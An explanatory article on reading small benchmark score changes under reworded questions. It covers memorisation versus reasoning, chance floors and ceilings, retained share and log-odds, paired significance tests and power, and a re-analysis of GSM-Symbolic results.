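# How to interpret small accuracy changes when question wording varies

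## What a test with reworded questions measures

A language model is an AI system that learns from a very large body of text and answers questions by generating text. Researchers test these models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Many benchmarks are public, and copies of their questions appear on websites and in teaching material. A model trained on those copies may have memorized the answers, in which case a high score would provide little evidence of how well it handles new questions.

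In one common check, researchers give a model each benchmark question twice, once in its original wording and once reworded, and compare the two scores. The score on the reworded questions is often a few percentage points lower, and sometimes it hardly changes. Whether either result is evidence about memory or reasoning depends on what else could have produced it.

### Four kinds of question

The answer to "In what year was Mary Shelley born?" is 1797. A paraphrase is a rewording that keeps the meaning and the correct answer, such as "What is Mary Shelley's year of birth?" An indirect reference describes a thing instead of naming it, as in "In what year was the author of *Frankenstein* born?" The answer is still 1797, but the model must first identify the unnamed thing, called the bridge entity, which here is Mary Shelley.

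A template variant is a new question made by changing the names or numbers in an existing one. For example, the original question might be "Nadia has 14 pencils and buys 3 boxes of 6 pencils. How many pencils does she have now?" The answer is 32. A variant is "Omar has 11 pencils and buys 4 boxes of 5 pencils. How many pencils does he have now?" The answer is 31, so a model that has only memorized "32" will get it wrong.

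In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) built the best-known template variants from 100 questions in GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. They marked the names and numbers that could change, set a range for each number, and added conditions that kept the problem sensible, such as requiring a division to give a whole number. They then generated 50 versions of each question. They kept the new numbers close to the original ranges because they wanted to test logic rather than arithmetic.

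Template variants aren't useful in the same way for factual questions. If we swap Mary Shelley for Jane Austen in a question about year of birth, we get a question about a different fact, and a model can answer one correctly without being able to answer the other.

### The basic terms

Baseline accuracy is the share of originally worded questions that a model answers correctly. Some of those correct answers may be lucky guesses. The chance level is the accuracy that guessing alone would give. It is 25% if the Shelley question offers four equally likely years, and close to zero if the model has to supply the year itself.

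A floor effect occurs when a score is so close to its lowest expected value that it has little room to fall. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models on questions with four options, where random guessing would score about 25%. Six of the models averaged 24%, and rewording can't lower such a score much. On open questions the floor can be zero. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, gave a small model, Qwen-3 0.6B, a set of hard factual questions. It scored 0.0% on both the original wording and the paraphrases, so its score was stable but had no room to fall.

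A ceiling effect occurs when scores are so close to 100% that they barely reflect differences in ability. In the same study, an 8-billion-parameter model and a 32-billion-parameter model both scored 100% on a sample of mathematics problems when they could reason at length before answering, so their scores on that sample can't be used to rank them.

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close equivalents of them, in a model's training data. Memorisation is a way of answering in which the model retrieves a stored question, answer or solution instead of working the answer out. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) defines memorisation more narrowly, as a model's ability to reproduce specific training sequences when suitably prompted. The wider definition fits reworded questions better, because a model can retrieve Mary Shelley's birth year, 1797, without reciting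 any particular sentence about her.

Robust reasoning means using a method that gives correct answers across wordings and on new cases of the same problem. A chain of thought is the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer, such as "3 boxes of 6 make 18, and 14 plus 18 is 32". These steps may let the model compute an answer it has not stored.

### Three sources of a correct answer

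Suppose a model answers the first Shelley question with "1797". It may have relied on memory of the exact wording, perhaps because a quiz page in its training data contained the same question followed by the year. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) describes a very similar case, in which a model may correctly complete "Abraham Lincoln was born in" and still fail when asked which city he was born in.

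In one experiment, researchers trained small models from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, then taught them to answer questions about some of those people and tested them on the rest. When the training data held one biography per person, with the facts always in the same order, the models memorised the text but did poorly on questions about it. Accuracy rose greatly when the training data included the same facts in varied wordings or with the sentences shuffled. So a model can memorise a sentence and still be unable to use the fact in it.

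The second possibility is that the model has stored the fact and can recall it from different wordings, so it also answers "1797" to the paraphrase. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, call this factual memorisation and distinguish it from verbatim memorisation, the exact reproduction of training text.

A correct answer that stays the same when the question is reworded is fairly weak evidence of knowledge. A model might link Mary Shelley's name so strongly to 1797, her birth year, that it gives that year in reply to any question about her that asks for a year, including the year of her death (1851). *Language Models as Knowledge Bases* (2020) describes an experiment on whether a model can still retrieve stored facts about birthplaces when the query is reworded. Rote memorisation was one expected outcome, and the design included control facts to distinguish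 real storage of a fact from a generic association.

The third source is a method that works on new cases. A model that solves the pencil problem by multiplying the number of boxes by the number of pencils in each, then adding the pencils Nadia already had, will also solve Omar's problem and any other with the same structure.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) draws similar distinctions under different names. It reserves "memorisation" for near-exact retrieval, uses "comprehension" for associations that hold up under paraphrase, and defines reasoning as a search through intermediate steps whose number depends on the problem. It also describes a grey zone between reasoning and pattern completion. A model that has seen three school mathematics problems may have to reason through a fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 may solve the next by completing a familiar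 pattern. A method can work on new problems and still be limited to ones like those it was learned from.

In the ideal case, leaving luck and slips aside, the three sources produce these results:

| Source of the correct answer | Original question | Paraphrase | Template variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall tied to the exact wording | right | wrong | wrong |
| Recall that survives rewording | right | right | wrong |
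| A method that works on new cases | right | right | right |

The paraphrase column matters most, but it only separates recall tied to the exact wording from everything else. A model that can recall the stored answer 32 however the question is worded will pass, and so will one that calculates it by multiplying and adding. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems generated from templates, says its paraphrase test "bounds memorized wording, not memorized methods", because the numbers and the structure of each problem stay the same.

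All variants of a template share their wording, so a model could still recognise the problem from its phrasing and fill the new numbers into a stored solution. *EngTrace* therefore paraphrases its templates as well.

Recall is the right way to answer a plain factual question. Nobody can work out Mary Shelley's year of birth by reasoning alone. Kirchenbauer and colleagues note that people almost always want a model to have facts that it can recall in new settings. A model that answers "1797" from memory to every wording has answered properly, and the question doesn't require any reasoning that the test could measure.

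### Two common inferences

Researchers often read a drop in accuracy as a sign of memorisation. Mirzadeh and colleagues found lower scores on their template variants than on the original GSM8K questions, and took this as a hint of contamination. They also proposed that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) still cites the lower scores as suggesting that some GSM8K performance comes from memorisation. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, reached a similar but more guarded conclusion after two models lost 6 to 10 points on paraphrased science questions. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, make the strictest version of the assumption, stating that a purely reasoning-based model "would show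 zero drop".

Some papers make the converse inference and treat a stable score as a sign of reasoning. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports a test in 11 languages that paraphrased school mathematics problems the models could already solve without writing any steps. The models usually solved more than 70% of the paraphrases, again without written steps, and the paper cites this as evidence of "genuine reasoning processes". It also cites a second test, which changed one number in each problem. Reddy M and Karmakar likewise called GPT-4o robust at its level of accuracy after its score moved from 58.8% to 59.4% on indirect questions.

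Both inferences have rivals.

A drop in accuracy may be noise. When the wording changes, models get some questions wrong that they had answered correctly and others right that they had answered incorrectly, and the change in score is only the difference between the two. Faghih and colleagues found that accuracy mostly moved by 0 to 5 points across 13 models, while paraphrasing changed the result on up to 23% of questions. A different selection of questions could have given a different net change.

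The size of a drop in accuracy also depends on the starting score. A model that scores well above chance can lose more points than one that scores near chance, so the model with the larger drop did not necessarily memorise more.

A model can also lose points by giving the right answer in a form that the scoring program misreads. Navarro Carranza required a single letter in a fixed format and suspected that this rule, rather than missing knowledge, caused some of the errors.

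The rewording may also have changed the question's meaning. Researchers usually have another language model write the paraphrases, and that model makes mistakes. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an audit of 400 such paraphrases, 13 of which contained different numbers from the original. A model that answers the altered question correctly is then marked wrong against the original answer.

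Even a faithful rewording can make a question harder. Calling Mary Shelley "the author of *Frankenstein*" requires the model to recall another fact. A template variant can also involve harder arithmetic. A problem with 47 pencils and 13 boxes of 16 requires the same method as Nadia's problem but gives more chances for an arithmetic error. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), a re-evaluation of GSM-Symbolic, investigates whether arithmetic contributes to the lower scores.

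Most of these explanations can also account for a score that does not change. The model may gain as many items as it loses, or the test may have too few questions to detect a real fall. A score at the floor cannot fall further, and a model that scores at the ceiling may find both versions easy for any number of reasons. In multiple-choice tests, researchers often reword the question but not the options, so a model that recognises the options keeps its advantage.

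Rewording can also make a question easier, which can hide a drop in accuracy. One paraphrase in the audit of 400 changed "five pen pals and stopped writing to two" to "the remaining 3", so the model no longer had to subtract.

Finally, the training data may contain paraphrases of the test questions. A model trained on a dozen wordings of the Shelley question may have memorised them all, and a new wording will probably resemble one of them. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, use the term "semantic duplicates" for training examples that look different from a test question but are similar enough that learning to solve them is enough to solve the test question. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, which is public, and found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short programming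 tasks. The usual filters for removing test questions look mainly for matching text, and all the filters the researchers tried, combined, caught fewer than 1% of the MBPP duplicates.

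## Why a low or very high starting score hides a drop

Suppose a researcher rewords a four-option multiple-choice test and two models each lose 3 points, one starting from 31% and the other from 85%. Guessing would score about 25%, so the first model started 6 points above guessing and lost half of that margin. The second started 60 points above guessing and lost a twentieth of its margin.

### The know-or-guess model

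Assume that a language model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. It gets all the known questions right, and on the others it succeeds at the chance level c. Its accuracy A is then

A = k + (1 − k)c

and solving for k gives the share of questions it knows:

k = (A − c) / (1 − c)

If rewording wiped out all of this knowledge, the model would have to guess every answer and would score c. So the largest drop that a loss of knowledge can cause is A − c. With four options, c is 25%:

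| Baseline accuracy | Share known (k) | Largest drop | A 3-point drop as a share of the above-chance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 8% | 6 points | 50% |
| 40% | 20% | 15 points | 20% |
| 55% | 40% | 30 points | 10% |
| 85% | 80% | 60 points | 5% |

The number of options also matters. With ten options the chance level is 10%, so a model at 31% answers roughly 23% of the questions without guessing and can fall by 21 points before it reaches chance. On open questions the chance level is close to zero, so nearly the whole score reflects knowledge. But a model that answers only 4% of them correctly can lose at most 4 points, even if it has memorised all of those answers word for word.

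The same correction can be written as a scoring rule. *STEER-ME* (2025), a benchmark of economic reasoning, awards one point for each right answer and subtracts 1/(number of options − 1) for each wrong one. On 100 four-option questions, 31 right and 69 wrong answers earn 31 − 69/3 = 8 points, which matches the 8% in the table. *MuseBench* (2026), a benchmark on the audiovisual arts, applies an equivalent rule to each question separately because the number of options varies. A wrong answer loses a third of a point when there are four options and a full point when there are two.

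### The retained share

The retained share is the part of the above-chance score that survives rewording. If A′ is the accuracy on the reworded questions, then

retained share = (A′ − c) / (A − c)

A model that falls from 31% to 28% on four-option questions retains 50%, and one that falls from 85% to 82% retains 95%.

Comparing retained shares can reverse a conclusion drawn from points. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) used a language model to substitute synonyms in the questions and options of MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge. Among the 23 models they tested, larger ones lost more points (the correlation with size was 0.84), which they took to suggest that larger models are less robust on this test. GPT-OSS-120b, which has about 120 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), fell from 86.1% to 76.4%. Gemma 3 1B, with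 about one billion, fell only from 38.8% to 36.1%.

Gemma 3 1B could lose only 13.8 points before falling to chance. It kept 80% of that margin, while GPT-OSS-120b kept 84% of its 61.1-point margin. The other models with a stated size show a similar pattern. Those with at least 20 billion parameters kept 82% to 84%, and the smaller ones kept 76% to 82%, excluding two that scored near or below chance.

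These shares vary surprisingly little, given how much the models differ in ability. One possible reason is that the synonyms made roughly a fifth of the questions unanswerable for every model. (If rewording spoils a share s of the questions, any model that fits the know-or-guess formula will retain 1 − s.) A synonym could spoil a question by replacing a standard term. In one of the paper's examples, the option "Hierarchy of needs", the standard name of Abraham Maslow's theory, became "Ladder of necessities".

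The retained share is unstable when the baseline is near chance, because its denominator, A − c, approaches zero. An error of one point in the new score moves the retained share by 1.7 percentage points if the baseline is 85%, by 17 if it is 31%, and by 100 if it is 26%. In the synonym study, Llama 3.2 1B fell from 25.7% to 24.8%, which gives a retained share of −29%. Gemma 3 270M scored 13.3% before and 13.6% after, both far below chance, which gives a retained share of 97%. Neither figure is meaningful, because the retained share is only useful when the baseline is well above chance. Even then, it needs a confidence interval.

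### Where the assumptions fail

A language model may know part of an answer, which the know-or-guess model doesn't allow for. A language model that never knows the answer but can always rule out two of the four options will score 50%, and the formula will give an estimate that it knows a third of the answers. If rewording makes the wrong options harder to rule out, its score will fall even though it never knew any of the answers. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) describes elimination scoring, which measures partial knowledge more directly by having test-takers cross out wrong options until they are no longer sure.

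Some wrong options are also more tempting than others. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, analysed the responses of 189 models to 31,554 multiple-choice questions. In one science question the correct answer was "the Sun", and "Saturn" was a plausible wrong answer for models with partial knowledge. Taking into account which wrong option a model chose roughly doubled the information that a question gave about the model's ability. If models guessed blindly, that choice would have added no information.

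A tempting wrong option can push accuracy below chance. If it attracts 60% of the answers and the other three options share the rest equally, the correct one gets only 13%. Gemma 3 270M's score of 13.3% probably has a different cause, because it covers almost 16,000 questions and few of them are likely to be that misleading. A model that always chose the same position would score about 25% if the correct answers were spread evenly across positions. So a score this low suggests that many of the model's replies didn't name an option in a form that the scoring program accepted. The real floor for such a model is below 25%, and the formula gives an impossible k of −16%.

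Item response theory, a set of statistical models for test results, offers a fuller treatment. Its three-parameter model gives the probability P that a test-taker answers a question correctly:

P = c + (1 − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The guessing parameter, c, is the probability that a test-taker with almost no ability answers correctly. This is the know-or-guess formula with k replaced by a probability that rises smoothly with ability.

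*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) fixes the guessing parameter at one divided by the number of options, while *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) estimates it separately for each question. Separate estimates can allow for tempting options, but Fei and colleagues point out that the data usually don't determine them well. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) adds that in language models the parameter may reflect memorisation or learned shortcuts as well as guessing. A weak model that has memorised a hard question will answer it correctly, which can look like a high guessing rate.

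Because the curve is S-shaped, drops tend to be small at both ends of the scale. Suppose rewording adds 0.5 to the difficulty of every question, with a at 1 and c at 25%. A model that scores 31% will lose about 2 points, one that scores 62% will lose 9, and one that scores 96% will again lose about 2.

The small losses at the two ends support different conclusions, though. The model at 31% can't lose more than 6 points, while the model at 96% could lose 71, and would if it had only memorised the exact wording of the questions. A stable score near 100% is therefore evidence against recall tied to the wording, provided that the paraphrases weren't also in the training data. Stability near chance is evidence of almost nothing. A very high score can still hide added difficulty, because questions that are very easy for a model can become somewhat harder without lowering its score much.

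### Points, ratios and log-odds

Researchers can also express a drop as a ratio or as a change in log-odds. The log-odds of a score A are the natural logarithm of A/(1 − A), which is 0 at 50% and grows without limit as the score approaches 100%.

Suppose a strong model falls from 95% to 90% on a test with open questions, and a weaker one falls from 55% to 50%. Both lose 5 points. The strong model's errors double, from 5% to 10%, while the weaker model's rise by only a ninth, from 45% to 50%. The strong model's log-odds fall by 0.75 and the weaker model's by 0.20. By both measures, the strong model lost more. But the weaker model lost more as a share of its starting score, keeping 91% of it while the strong model kept 95%.

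The right measure depends on what the rewording does. If it makes each model lose the same proportion of the answers it knew, the retained share will be the same for models of every strength. If it makes every question harder by the same amount, the models' log-odds will fall by roughly the same amount, at least on open questions. In both cases, the number of points a model loses will depend on its starting score.

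The synonym study fits the idea of a fixed proportion fairly well. Template variants look more like a case of added difficulty. Enevoldsen, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, prepared 100 of the GSM-Symbolic templates in 15 languages and generated 20 variants of each. Accuracy was 3.14 points lower on the variants than on the original questions, and the researchers' statistical model put the average loss at 0.30 in log-odds. Three of their models, averaged over the languages, show how much the measure matters:

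| Model | Original questions | Variants | Points lost | Log-odds lost | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B, with reasoning | 96.3% | 94.9% | 1.4 | 0.34 | 99% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 51.1% | 43.4% | 7.7 | 0.31 | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 6.5% | 5.4% | 1.1 | 0.20 | 83% |

OLMo 2 13B lost more than five times as many points as either of the others, yet the losses in log-odds are similar. (The two small losses are rough figures, since each average is uncertain by about 1.4 points.)

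Enevoldsen and colleagues also found no correlation between the loss in points and a model's accuracy (−0.02). This is a little misleading, because this kind of correlation coefficient only measures straight-line trends. Average loss per model was small at both ends of the accuracy range and large in the middle. Models that scored above 90% on the original questions lost 0.8 to 2.6 points, and those between 30% and 66% lost 4.1 to 7.7. Of the three weakest models in the analysis, one gained 0.7 points and the other two lost little more than 1.

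### Why "more robust" can depend on the scale

Psychologists ran into this problem decades ago. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined an experiment in which people recall something after 5 or 20 seconds, under two conditions. Recall falls over time in both conditions, but further in one. The larger drop doesn't necessarily mean that forgetting is faster in that condition, because the experiment measures the probability of a correct answer, which may not have a straight-line relationship with the quality of the memory. Loftus drew four curves that might relate the two. With two of the curves, forgetting was faster in the condition with the larger drop, with another it was equally fast in both conditions, and with the last it was slower.

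Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, use a 100-kilometre drive to show that whether two effects are equal can depend on the scale. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves about 14, so the two improvements are equal in speed but not in travel time. An interaction, meaning a difference between two effects, is "removable" if some change of scale that keeps the scores in the same order would make it disappear. When they showed made-up results to 100 psychology students and academics, only four recognised the removable interaction. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, a later paper on the same problem, lists right-or-wrong outcomes and scales with floors and ceilings, both of which are features of benchmark scores, among the situations where it arises.

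"Model X is more robust than model Y" is a claim about an interaction, because it compares the effect of rewording on two models. For GPT-OSS-120b and Gemma 3 1B, the interaction is removable, meaning that a change of scale can make it disappear. GPT-OSS-120b lost more points (9.7 against 2.7) and more log-odds (0.65 against 0.12), but it kept a larger share of its above-chance score.

Sometimes one model's drop is larger than another's on any scale that keeps the scores in order. In the synonym study, GPT-OSS-20b fell from 81.4% to 71.8%, and GPT-4.1 mini fell from 80.7% to 72.4%. GPT-OSS-20b started ahead and finished behind, so it lost more in both points and log-odds. But the models were less than one point apart before and after the wording changed, so sampling error could overturn this result.

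Wagenmakers and colleagues also warn about scores at chance or at the ceiling, where tests have little power to detect small differences. A nonsignificant result there is poor evidence that no difference exists. If a strong model's score drops significantly after rewording and a near-chance model's score does not, the weaker model may still be sensitive to rewording.

The starting score also affects measures of consistency. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) concluded that models become robust as they master a task, which is almost the opposite of what Kostić and colleagues concluded. They gave nine models questions from six datasets in 24 configurations, which varied the wording and other features of the prompt. A question counted as robust only if all 24 answers agreed. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in this measure.

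The study compared its results with a random baseline that assumes the same probability of success on every question in every configuration. For a model with 85% accuracy, this baseline gives consistent answers on only 2% of questions (0.85 to the power of 24). But a model that either knows the answer or guesses, and scores 85% on four-option questions, knows 80% of the answers and will give those consistently. Beating the random baseline by a wide margin may therefore only show that some questions are reliably easier for a model than others, and some of the link between accuracy and consistency would exist anyway.

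Agreement also has a chance level. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) corrects its agreement rates for chance, which it sets at one half for yes-or-no judgements and one fifth for questions with five options.

### Retesting only the questions a model got right

Rewording only the questions that a model answered correctly selects lucky guesses along with real knowledge, even though only correct answers can be lost.

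The know-or-guess model that scores 31% on 100 four-option questions knows 8 of the answers and guesses another 23 correctly. Suppose we retest it on those 31 questions with the same wording but the options in a new order, so that it has to guess again. It should get the 8 known questions right and about a quarter of the 23, for a total of about 13.75, or 44% of the 31. Its accuracy on these questions would fall from 100% to 44% even though the wording did not change.

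In general, the expected share is (k + (1 − k)c²)/A. For a model with 85% accuracy, the share is 96%, so this procedure makes weak models look much more fragile than strong ones.

The illusion disappears if the researcher retests all 100 questions. The model then loses about 17 of its lucky guesses but gains about 17 of the 69 questions it got wrong before, so its expected score is still 31%. If only the correctly answered questions are available, the researcher can retest the model on both the original and reworded versions, reshuffling the options each time, and compare the two new scores.

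The same issue can affect open questions. A model may solve a problem on some attempts and fail on others, so selecting the problems it solved favours those on which it happened to do well. The test in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, described earlier, selected problems this way, so the models might have failed on some of them if retested with the original wording.

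### Measuring the floor and checking for a ceiling

One divided by the number of options is only an estimate of the floor, so it is better to measure the floor directly. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) reports the average of 1/(number of options) along with a question-blind baseline, which picks the option that was most often correct in the training data without using the question. As a further check, the paper pairs each question with the options from a different question. A model that relies on the question should then fall to chance.

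The choice of floor can change the result a lot. If a model falls from 41% to 38% on four-option questions, it retains 81% of its accuracy above a floor of 25%, the score expected from random guessing. If the model could score 35% from the options alone, and that score is used as the floor, it retains only 50%.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, applies a similar idea to probes. A probe is a simple program that tries to predict some fact from a language model's internal activity, and researchers often take a high probe score as evidence that the model represents that fact. Garg calculates a floor without using the language model at all, by testing how well simple features of the input text predict the same fact. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The normalised score is

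(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

This formula gives k when the floor is chance and the ceiling is 100%, and it gives the retained share when the ceiling is the baseline accuracy instead.

One example is a model trained on the board game Othello, in which players flip each other's discs. A published probe identified the contents of the board's squares with 74% accuracy, far above the chance level of 46%. But a predictor that used only who had placed each disc, and ignored flips, reached 80%, so the probe's score was no evidence that the model tracked flips. A different probe of such a model reached 99%, well above a floor of 81%, which is much better evidence.

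Garg also shows that a score can fall because the best possible score has fallen. In a statistical task where this ceiling is known, a change in the data lowered a probe's score from 0.64 to 0.40. The same change lowered the ceiling from 0.82 to 0.47, and the normalised score rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.82. The model's internal representation was about as good as before, but the data contained less information. A vague paraphrase could have a similar effect on a benchmark, because no model can reliably answer an ambiguous question.

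Enevoldsen and colleagues found that larger models show a smaller gap between languages that are common on the web and languages that are rare there. However, large models score close to 100% in English, so the gap might have narrowed only because the English scores had no room to rise. The researchers had to check for this ceiling in their multilingual data, where about a quarter of the scores for individual models and languages were above 90%.

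The researchers repeated the analysis with only the 20 models that scored below 90% in English. None of these models scored above 90% in any language, and they still ranged from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. The estimated effect shrank from −0.265 to −0.188 but remained statistically significant. The researchers concluded that the ceiling accounted for roughly a quarter to a third of the original estimate and that the rest was real.

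The researchers also reported a simpler check, which deleted every individual score above 90% and gave an estimate of −0.245. They didn't treat it as their main evidence because deleting results based on their own outcome biases the estimate, which is another form of the selection trap. If two equally able models score 91% and 89% by chance, only the 91% is deleted. Choosing whole models by their English scores reduces this bias but doesn't entirely remove it, since those scores are also part of the analysis. In a rewording test, researchers can avoid it by using one half of the questions to choose the models and the other half to measure the drop.

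## Sampling error and the re-analysis of GSM-Symbolic

When a model answers the same questions in two wordings, some of its results change. Lost items go from right to wrong, and gained items go from wrong to right. With n questions, the drop in accuracy is

drop = (lost − gained) / n

Suppose a model answers 500 questions in both wordings, losing 40 items and gaining 25. Its accuracy falls by 15/500, or 3 points. A different 500 questions of the same kind would have given somewhat different counts. The standard error estimates how much the drop would typically vary from one such set to another:

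standard error = √(((lost + gained)/n − drop²) / n) = √((0.13 − 0.0009) / 500) ≈ 0.016

The standard error is 1.6 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed drop, so it runs from about −0.2 to 6.2 points. The true drop could be zero or twice the observed drop.

This calculation is "paired" because it compares the two results for each question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends pairing whenever two sets of results cover the same questions, since hard questions tend to be hard both times and that shared difficulty cancels out in the difference. If we treated scores of 80% and 77% as coming from unrelated sets of 500 questions, the standard error would be 2.6 points and the interval would run from −2.1 to 8.1.

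### McNemar's test

McNemar's test uses only the questions whose result changed. If rewording makes no difference on average, each change is as likely to be a loss as a gain, so the 65 changes in the example should behave like 65 tosses of a fair coin. A split at least as uneven as 40 to 25 would come up about 8% of the time. This percentage is the p-value, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 5%.

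The same 3-point drop can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how many items changed:

| Lost | Gained | Drop | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 3 points | 1.1 to 4.9 | 0.4% |
| 40 | 25 | 3 points | −0.2 to 6.2 | 8% |
| 100 | 85 | 3 points | −2.3 to 8.3 | 30% |

Readers therefore cannot judge the drop from the two accuracies alone, but they could if a paper also reported the counts of lost and gained items.

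### How many questions a test needs

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a real effect of a given size. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop at the 5% level, the number of questions should be about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / drop²

where v is the variance of the change per question (0.129 in the example). A 3-point drop then requires about 1,100 questions. Miller works through a similar case with slightly less variance, gets 969, and suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions.

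Many rewording tests are much smaller. With 500 questions, the chance of detecting the 3-point drop is about 46%, and with 100 it is about 13%. Small tests also exaggerate the effects they detect. With 100 questions, a drop must be at least 7 points to be significant, so any significant drop would be more than twice the true 3-point drop.

When a model's answers vary between attempts, asking each question several times makes smaller differences detectable. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, taking ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Further repetition would help less and less, because it can't remove the uncertainty about which questions happened to be in the test.

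### Variants of the same question

Fifty variants of one question carry less information than fifty separate questions. A model that can solve the problem about Nadia's pencils will probably solve Omar's too. If each template has m variants and results within a template have a correlation of ρ, then n variants are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent questions. GSM-Symbolic has 5,000 variants from 100 templates. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth about 196 independent questions.

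Miller gives an example from MGSM, a benchmark that repeats 250 mathematics questions in several languages. Treating all 2,500 items as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, while grouping the translations of each question gave 1.62. The same correction applies to paraphrases. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) makes this correction by resampling whole questions, each with all its paraphrases. It also cites a finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40 to 60% too small.

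### The unchanged wording as a baseline

Some answers change even when the wording doesn't, because most models generate text partly at random. Researchers can measure this by running the original questions twice. If 20 answers go from right to wrong and 19 go from wrong to right between two identical runs, more than half of the 65 changes in the example would probably have happened without any rewording. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a check of this kind, which compares two samples from the same model, so the true difference is zero.

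This baseline is less useful under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable next word. Two identical runs will then give nearly identical answers, although a trivial change such as an extra space might still alter some of them. A better baseline is the variation among several equally good paraphrases. If the original wording scores 80% and ten paraphrases score between 76% and 83%, the original score is within the range expected from rewording.

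### Showing that there was no drop

A nonsignificant drop can mean the test was too small. Suppose the model had lost 33 items and gained 32. The drop would be 0.2 points, but the 95% interval would run from about −3.0 to 3.4, so a real drop of 3 points would still be possible.

An equivalence test addresses this by checking whether the drop is small enough to ignore. The researcher chooses a margin before seeing the results and concludes that the two wordings are equivalent only if the whole interval lies within it. The result above would pass with a margin of 5 points and fail with a margin of 2. The usual version uses a 90% interval, which is slightly easier to fit inside the margin. A 95% interval within 2 points of zero would require about 1,250 questions, even if the losses and gains balanced exactly.

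Researchers have to choose the margin before they see the interval, because someone who has seen an interval of −3.0 to 3.4 points can then decide that 3.5 points is negligible.

### What the 2024 study found

All of these issues come up in the debate over GSM-Symbolic. Mirzadeh and colleagues used the 50 variants of each question to make 50 test sets of 100 questions each. They tested 21 open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and four OpenAI models. Each prompt included eight solved problems and asked the model to work step by step. They used greedy decoding wherever they could.

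A single model's score varied from set to set, by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Most models also did worse on the variants than on the original questions. Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88.0% to an average of 82.1%, although GPT-4o barely changed (95.0% to 94.9%). Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Adding clauses that required more work lowered the scores much further. When problems had two extra clauses, Phi-3.5-mini solved only 44.8% of them.

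The largest drops came from adding a clause that was supposed to make no difference. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. With clauses like this, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, and Phi-3-mini's from 80.7% to 18.0%.

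Besides suspecting contamination, Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that current models were not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

The results table in GSM-Symbolic includes five pairs of models, each a base model and a version trained further to follow instructions, in which both models have the same average and standard deviation on the variants. For example, Gemma 7B scored 50% on the original questions and its instruction-following version scored 33%, yet the table gives both 25.6% on the variants, with a standard deviation of 3.25. Different models are very unlikely to match so exactly, so some of these figures are probably copies, which matters for the re-analyses.

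### The first re-analysis

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, re-analysed the published scores. They began by asking how much variation we should expect from chance. If a model answers each question correctly with probability p, its score on 100 questions will have a standard deviation of

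√(p(1 − p) / 100)

For a model at 79% accuracy, the predicted standard deviation is 4.1 points. Gemma 2 9B averaged 79.1% over the 50 sets, with a standard deviation of 3.0, so its scores varied less than predicted. This is probably because some templates are much easier than others, and a template that the model always solves adds nothing to the variation.

The formula also explains why Mirzadeh and colleagues found that scores varied more as the questions got harder. The term p(1 − p) is largest at 50%, so a model that falls from 82% to 45% should show more variation whatever method it uses. They had suggested that the variation grew because pattern-matching became harder.

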